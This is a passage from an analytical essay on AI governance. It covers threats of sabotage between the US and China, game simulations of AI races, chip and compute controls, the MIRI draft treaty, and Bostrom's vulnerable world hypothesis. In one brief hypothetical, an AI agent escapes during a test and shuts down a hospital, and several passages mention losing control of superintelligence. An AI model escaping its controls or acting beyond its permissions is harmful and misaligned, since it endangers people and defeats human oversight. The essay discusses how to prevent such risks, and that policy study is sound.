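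### Where the line is

Wildeford and Delaney also object that nobody knows which step would provoke an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a state can approach superintelligence gradually, with each training run only slightly larger than the last. Its rival may never find a moment that seems to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable line, and that rivals would have months or years to respond after a state crosses it, according to most projections. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly which attacks would qualify. If warnings fail, early and limited sabotage can show the other side that it has gone too far.

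Ambiguity can deter, but the comparison with infrastructure supports their case less than it seems to, because the automation of research, unlike the collapse of a power grid, may be neither sudden nor obvious. Rendall and colleagues think the self-reinforcing process may have begun, since AI agents already do much of the programming behind new AI. A rule against full automation would still allow a state to automate nearly all of the research.

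Sabotage is also a poor warning if its target mistakes it for an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some cyberattacks partly because training runs fail unpredictably, which hides the cause. Such an attack can delay a project, but its target will not learn what the attacker refuses to tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, but an attacker who wants to send a warning has to let the target know that the sabotage was deliberate.

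### Whether a leading state would stop

The leading state might seem easier to deter because it has more to lose. Suppose its status quo is worth 70. If it races, it has a 0.8 chance of success, worth 100, and a 0.2 chance of catastrophe, worth 0, so racing is worth 80 without sabotage. If sabotage would leave the state with 40, a 0.25 chance of sabotage is enough to make it hold back.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. If so, sabotage in the example would leave the leader at 70, the same as stopping, and the threat would deter the leader only if sabotage were certain.

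Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent a race. Threats tied to the most dangerous methods could steer a state towards safer ones, and defending against sabotage would use money it could have spent on research. The state would also expect harsher measures if it persisted. These points are reasonable, but the first two would make the race slower or safer without stopping it. Only harsher measures, such as depriving the state of valuable things unrelated to AI, would give it more reason to stop, and those are also the most likely to start a war.

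Stopping may also be more dangerous than the example assumes. Suppose the leader sees a 0.3 chance that its rival would use the pause to overtake and dominate it, and values that outcome at 10. The value of holding back then falls from 70 to 52. If sabotage would still leave the leader with 40, the chance of sabotage needed to deter it rises from 0.25 to 0.7. Delaney's first two estimates imply about a 0.42 chance that China would act against an American project. In this example, a 0.42 chance would deter an American government that trusted China to stop too, but not one that saw a 0.3 chance of China exploiting the pause.

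A threat to strike a state's AI project must therefore come with what Schelling called the corresponding assurance, in this case that the state will not suffer the domination it feared if it stops the project. Japan had little such assurance in 1941. If it had left China, it would still have depended on American oil, and a later president could have stopped the sales again to demand something else.

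Assurance is just as important for the trailing state, which has less reason to attack if it expects to keep its independence after losing. But Delaney points out that a promise made before one country becomes dominant is hard to enforce afterwards, when nobody can pressure that country. He suggests that the United States could build the promise into its AI. The system would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create another system without this rule. China would need a way to check that the rule was there and worked, and the United States might not want to limit itself so severely.

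### Whether states would rather race or stop together

Mutual restraint is easier if neither side would want to race even when the other holds back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is the case with superintelligence. It starts from the usual assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Under those assumptions, the paper argues, a race invites attack by rivals and risks losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even a successful project could destroy democracy at home by giving the few people who control it power over everyone else.

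They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

How much trust the two sides need depends on how attractive it is to race alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a race between them is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0.

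| Value of racing while the rival holds back | Chance of the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 12 | no chance suffices |

The game in the last row is a prisoner's dilemma, so Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on states being afraid to win the race alone. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence may want to win alone, and leaders who expect to hold the resulting power may not mind the threat to democracy. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that some influential Americans want to win.

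A hypothetical example shows how a cautious state might race anyway. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It goes ahead, even though this endangers humanity. Inspections that are far from perfect could change this decision, because the United States would stop if they convinced it that the chance of China going ahead was below 10%.

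A state that opens its data centres to inspectors may reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this would wreck a treaty on AI in general, since armies and businesses use the same systems. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because building it would require unusually large data centres that states could keep separate from military computers. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could train superintelligence across many small sites or with much less computing power.

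Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any voluntary halt would last without the threat of force. Their view is compatible with an agreement to halt if inspections come first and states use sabotage only against a state that breaks the agreement or refuses inspection. Without inspections, a state might attack a harmless project because of a false rumour.

### What happened in the Intelligence Rising games

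In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) compiles the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators, who oversaw 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from completing the most advanced AI. These attacks were often cyberattacks, but a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator asked each side in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

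The facilitators saw careful safety work fail because the trailing side started a conflict to avoid permanent domination. The losing players attacked even when the winner's AI might have been safe, which supports the argument about assurance. The facilitators came to believe that countries need to guarantee each other's independence before anyone builds an AI that could give one side that kind of dominance.

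The games show that losing players readily think of attacking, but they are weak evidence of how likely a real government would be to do it. The study does not count how often each outcome occurred, and it depends on the memories of people who helped run the game. Players do not die in a simulated war, and they know that the game is about to end, so they have little reason to protect their reputation or wait for a better opportunity. The rules also encouraged conflict by rewarding players who gained military or cyber power.

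### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have not yet offered each other this kind of assurance. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes their first formal meeting, in Switzerland in 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls on China. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Still, in November 2024 the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

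Export controls on advanced chips raise some of the same problems as the oil embargo. They make it harder for China to win a race, but if Chinese leaders come to see them as a plan to keep their country permanently weak, waiting will look worse. The resemblance is limited because China makes chips of its own, and chips aren't used up like the oil the Japanese navy burned. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, and that China does not clearly behave as if it were racing to build superintelligence. They warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing.

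After a summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and promised another exchange by November, while Beijing called them an AI dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November. On 11 November, the Russian state media outlet Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The report does not say whether the November exchange had taken place.

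Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which McGuire thinks makes cooperation harder. That belief may also make China less likely to attack, because a state that expects to catch up has reason to wait.

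Rendall and colleagues suggest research on AI safety as a place to start, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its systems. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods could signal that a country does not intend to race, but it would not guarantee the other country's independence.

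The incident channel could prevent a war that starts with an accident. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might stop China from treating it as an attack. But China would have to believe the explanation, which would be harder if the two countries were also secretly sabotaging each other's AI projects. A government that had corrupted its rival's training run could hardly report that through the channel, and after the rival found out, it might suspect that even an honest report of an accident was a cover story.

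## Denying the means to developers whom incentives do not reach

If an actor's life is already as bad as any punishment (S equals P in the decision rule), punishment deters the actor only if it is certain. A reward fails if the actor wants nothing a government can offer. The remaining option is to prevent the actor from building or running a dangerous system.

Denying an actor the means to succeed works without the actor's consent, and sometimes it also deters the actor from trying. Suppose an actor values success at 100 and values the status quo, failure and punishment all at 0, and the effort of an attempt is worth −10. With a 0.3 chance of success, the expected value of trying is 20. If chip controls cut that chance to 0.05, the expected value falls to −5 and the actor gives up.

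Some actors would try however low their odds of success, so controls have to stop them every time. If 20 such groups each make one attempt and the controls stop 95% of attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one group gets through. Lowering that chance to 5% would mean stopping about 99.7% of attempts.

### What a dangerous project needs

Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 a second, and developers may get half that in practice. At that rate, finishing in 100 days would take about 23,000 H100s. The chips would cost around $730 million at 2025 prices, and they alone would draw about 16 megawatts. A bankrupt company or a small sect could hardly buy that many chips, and hiding them would be even harder.

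| What the project needs | How a government can track or withhold it | How a developer can get round this |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Few companies make them, so it can license and record every sale | Smuggling, or buying chips already in use |
| Power and buildings | Satellites and electricity companies can spot large sites | Spreading the work over small sites |
| Skilled people | It can interview them and reward informers | Recruiting abroad, or using AI to do the research |
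| Research methods | It can restrict publication | Using what researchers have already published |
| A trained model | Companies can guard the file | Stealing one copy, or downloading a public one |

The last row, model weights, is the most troublesome. Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Whoever has them can skip the training, run the model on far fewer chips than training requires, and remove its safeguards. Companies publish the weights of open-weight models for anyone to download, and no government can recall them afterwards.

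### Keeping chips and models from terrorists

Besides proposing that states threaten rivals with sabotage, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with good records might be exempt, as long as they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check their chips against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits. Owners would have to prove that they had scrapped old chips.

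The chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach it from known points. That is accurate enough to show which country the chip is in, and the chip could shut down if it isn't allowed there. Chips might also need regular permission to keep working, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

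Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to keep model weights from well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but think it implausible that companies could keep them from a superpower. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send much of that talent abroad. States would also agree not to allow the publication of models as capable as expert virologists. Companies that sell access to such models would check who their customers were, so that they could serve virologists while refusing anonymous users.

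The case for concentrating on chips rests partly on a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests. Computing power therefore matters a great deal, but the amount needed for a given ability could change over time.

### A draft agreement to halt development everywhere

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, wants to deny the means to everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft of a moratorium, modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons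 treaties.

The MIRI draft sets these limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Training that takes more than 10^22 operations needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have to be in monitored facilities.

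Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Their main limit of 10^24 operations is below the estimated amount used to train two models that anyone can already download, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24). An unmonitored group of 16 chips running at half its maximum speed would need about four years to reach that limit, but only about two weeks to pass 10^22 operations, where monitoring is supposed to start.

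The United States and China would run the agreement together, and each could veto any decision. Their intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by tracing sales and electricity use, and inspectors would have continuing access to the large sites. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this restriction by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

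A country that stayed outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then disrupt the project by other means. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government could not avoid these measures by claiming a harmless purpose.

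| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access to the means | Terrorists and small hostile states | Everyone, for training above the limits |
| Leading companies | Continue, with better security | Stop developing more capable general models |
| Existing chips | Governments track advanced chips | Governments find them and monitor all large groups |
| Research | Companies guard sensitive ideas | Governments ban research that advances towards superintelligence |
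| Main restraint on rival superpowers | Threats of sabotage | Joint limits and inspections |

Which plan is better depends on where the danger comes from. If terrorists are the main worry, the plan of Hendrycks and colleagues is better because it gives up much less. It does little, though, about a rich, overconfident company with its own chips. The MIRI agreement would stop that company along with everybody else, but it would also delay useful AI, give up America's lead and expose some secrets to inspectors, as Scher and colleagues concede.

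They also considered destroying the chips. Without them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave plenty of time to stop it. They decided to keep the chips so that people could continue to use safe AI, and rely on inspectors to notice a violation quickly.

Neither plan is in force at the end of 2026, although the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26. Developers above these thresholds have to assess risks and report serious incidents, but both laws let them continue training. The thresholds are 10 and 100 times higher than the one above which the MIRI agreement would ban training. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not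 yet willing to adopt their full plan, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Why controls weaken with time

A limit on computing power becomes less effective as researchers learn to build equally capable systems with less of it. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall to about a third each year. The table applies that rate to a dangerous system that takes 10^26 operations today. Its last column assumes 16 H100s, the largest group the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored, running at half their maximum speed.

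| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed after four years | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 400 years |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5 years |
| Sixfold | 8 × 10^22 | 4 months |
| Sixteenfold | 1.5 × 10^21 | 2 days |

At threefold, the group in the table still needs several years to train the system, and inspectors have a fair chance of finding the group in that time, but at sixteenfold it could finish over a weekend.

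The true rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the required computing power halves about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8- to 5.3-fold improvement a year. In January 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold a year. A sixfold yearly improvement is a little above the historical range. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, so a sixteenfold yearly improvement would require an advance that big about every nine months. They worry more about sudden jumps of this kind than about steady progress, because a jump could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

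The rate also determines how long a control delays a group. If smuggling controls leave the group with a tenth of the chips it wanted, a threefold yearly improvement makes up the difference in about two years, and a sixteenfold yearly improvement does so in ten months. The group has to know the new methods to benefit, so the delay is longer if companies keep them secret.

The MIRI agreement includes a controversial ban on research because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, the largest group of chips that is safe to leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to a fifth of one within four years, which is close to a powerful home computer. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. The ban would slow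 algorithmic progress, but it would not stop research in countries outside the agreement or in secret projects within it.

Waiting makes the agreement harder to design. It dates from November 2025, and if methods become three times as efficient in a year, the main limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 operations to exclude the same abilities. The agreement's governing council could lower the limits as methods improved. In an emergency, its technical director could lower them alone, but only for 30 days.

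Open-weight models shorten the time further. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much. Still, if a company discovers that its newest closed model could help someone make a biological weapon, the world may have only months before a second company publishes a similar model that anyone can download. Guarding the first company's weights would not help much after that, so governments would have to stop the second company from publishing.

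### The few who would destroy the world

If dangerous AI one day runs on ordinary computers, chip controls will no longer keep it from people who want a catastrophe. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers what a society could do then. His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

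Bostrom illustrates the idea with an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but a few would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Punishment cannot stop all of them, even if the police catch every offender afterwards.

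Bostrom estimates that even if help or persuasion halved the number of such people, the risk from this kind of technology would fall by only 5% or 10%. We do not know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It might be one person with a virus or thousands with bombs. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to a million, there is about a 5% chance that it lies in that gap. If the scale stops at 1,000, the chance is about 10%.

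This seriously limits what incentives can achieve. Even a programme that won over half of all would-be mass murderers, which would be a remarkable success, might leave most of the danger in place. Bostrom is more hopeful about the early years of a technology, when only people with special training or equipment can use it. Screening the staff of a few laboratories can then reduce the risk considerably. Chip controls are useful because they keep the number of capable people small for longer.

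Once the technology is easy for everyone to use, the only general solution Bostrom sees is for the police to stop people before they act. He describes an extreme version in which everybody wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, and software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. The system would take years to build, so a government that waited for the threat to appear might be too late. He suggests that a government could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off.

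### Tyranny, abuse and error

A government could use the cameras against its opponents. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He quotes a warning that even a system used only with warrants would be hard to dismantle and would tempt whoever controlled it later. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve each search. Bostrom does not claim that this would be enough, and he does not reach an overall verdict in his paper on whether the surveillance would be worth it.

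Even honest officials would make many mistakes. Suppose one person in a million wants to destroy the world, or about 8,000 people. A system that identified 99% of them and wrongly accused 0.1% of everyone else would accuse about eight million innocent people, 1,000 for each real plotter. It would also miss 80 plotters, and one might be enough to destroy the world. Bostrom thinks that if easy nuclear bombs had already destroyed several cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter, but public support would not make the policy just.

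Repression might also create more people who want revenge on the world. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group and that totalitarian rule radicalises many of its members. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The mechanism is plausible, though a novel is weak evidence of how often it occurs. If 100 people each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 63%. If surveillance halved each person's chance but the resentment it caused tripled the number of such people, the risk would rise to 78%.

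Ćirković would rather reduce repression and map possible technologies in advance, so that governments know which lines of research to avoid. Such a map would be valuable for AI because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, but the same uncertainty makes the map hard to make.

Others doubt that the world is so vulnerable. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is moving in this direction and warns against relying too much on governance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which it is extremely unlikely that any set of technologies would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with today's weak controls. He takes Bostrom's view seriously enough to doubt that all basic science should stay open forever, but he wants any new system to keep most of the benefits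 of a liberal society and admits he struggles with how to do this.

Governments can decide on chip controls without settling this dispute. As long as a dangerous system needs thousands of specialised chips, a government can monitor data centres without monitoring private homes. People who fear Bostrom's surveillance necklaces therefore have a reason to support chip controls, which may delay government demands for more intrusive measures.

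Critics could object that the MIRI agreement already goes too far, because it would let governments track researchers and ban some of their work. Scher and colleagues answer that the race to superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This is persuasive if superintelligence is near and controllable, but if it is far away, governments could have decades to misuse their new powers before the danger became real.

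### Controls depend on other people's incentives

Keeping chips from a fanatic who may be indifferent to rewards and threats depends on companies and governments that do respond to them. Controls can even weaken their resolve, because scarcity makes forbidden sales more profitable. In an earlier example, a 0.02 chance of punishment was enough to deter a chip dealer who stood to gain 2 from a forbidden sale. If controls made chips so scarce that the gain rose to 20, the chance would have to be 0.20. Inspections therefore have to improve as the black market becomes more profitable.

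Controls also make threats more effective by slowing projects down. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a secret project in any year, a chip shortage that stretches the work from one year to five raises the chance of discovery from 20% to 67%. If discovery always leads to punishment, that is enough to deter the developer with a status quo worth 20, who needed a 33% chance of punishment, but not the one with a status quo worth 5, who needed 83%.

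States have to cooperate too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Hendrycks and colleagues expect self-interest to lead China to help keep chips from terrorists, and compare this with American help in securing Soviet weapons materials in the 1990s. But their example of smuggling is a firm in Singapore that secretly sends chips to China. Chinese officials may be less eager to guard chips under a system that also tries to keep chips from China.

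Cutting a country off can leave it with less to lose, as the oil embargo did to Japan. Suppose a state outside the MIRI agreement has a status quo worth 60, and a secret AI project would give it a 0.4 chance of a success worth 100, with failure and punishment both worth 0. The state holds back because the project is worth only 40. If losing access to chips damages its economy and lowers the value of its status quo to 30, it will start the project unless it expects at least a 0.25 chance of punishment. If the lost chips also cut its chance of success to 0.2, the project is worth only 20 and the state still holds back. The most dangerous kind of outsider is a state that stockpiled chips beforehand, because it would suffer the economic damage while keeping most of its chance of success.

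Scher and colleagues would offer member states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In the example, if joining restored the status quo to 60, even the state with a stockpile would do better to join than to gamble. But that state would have to believe that the United States and China would keep providing security and access for decades, even though either could veto any change to the rules and it would have no vote.
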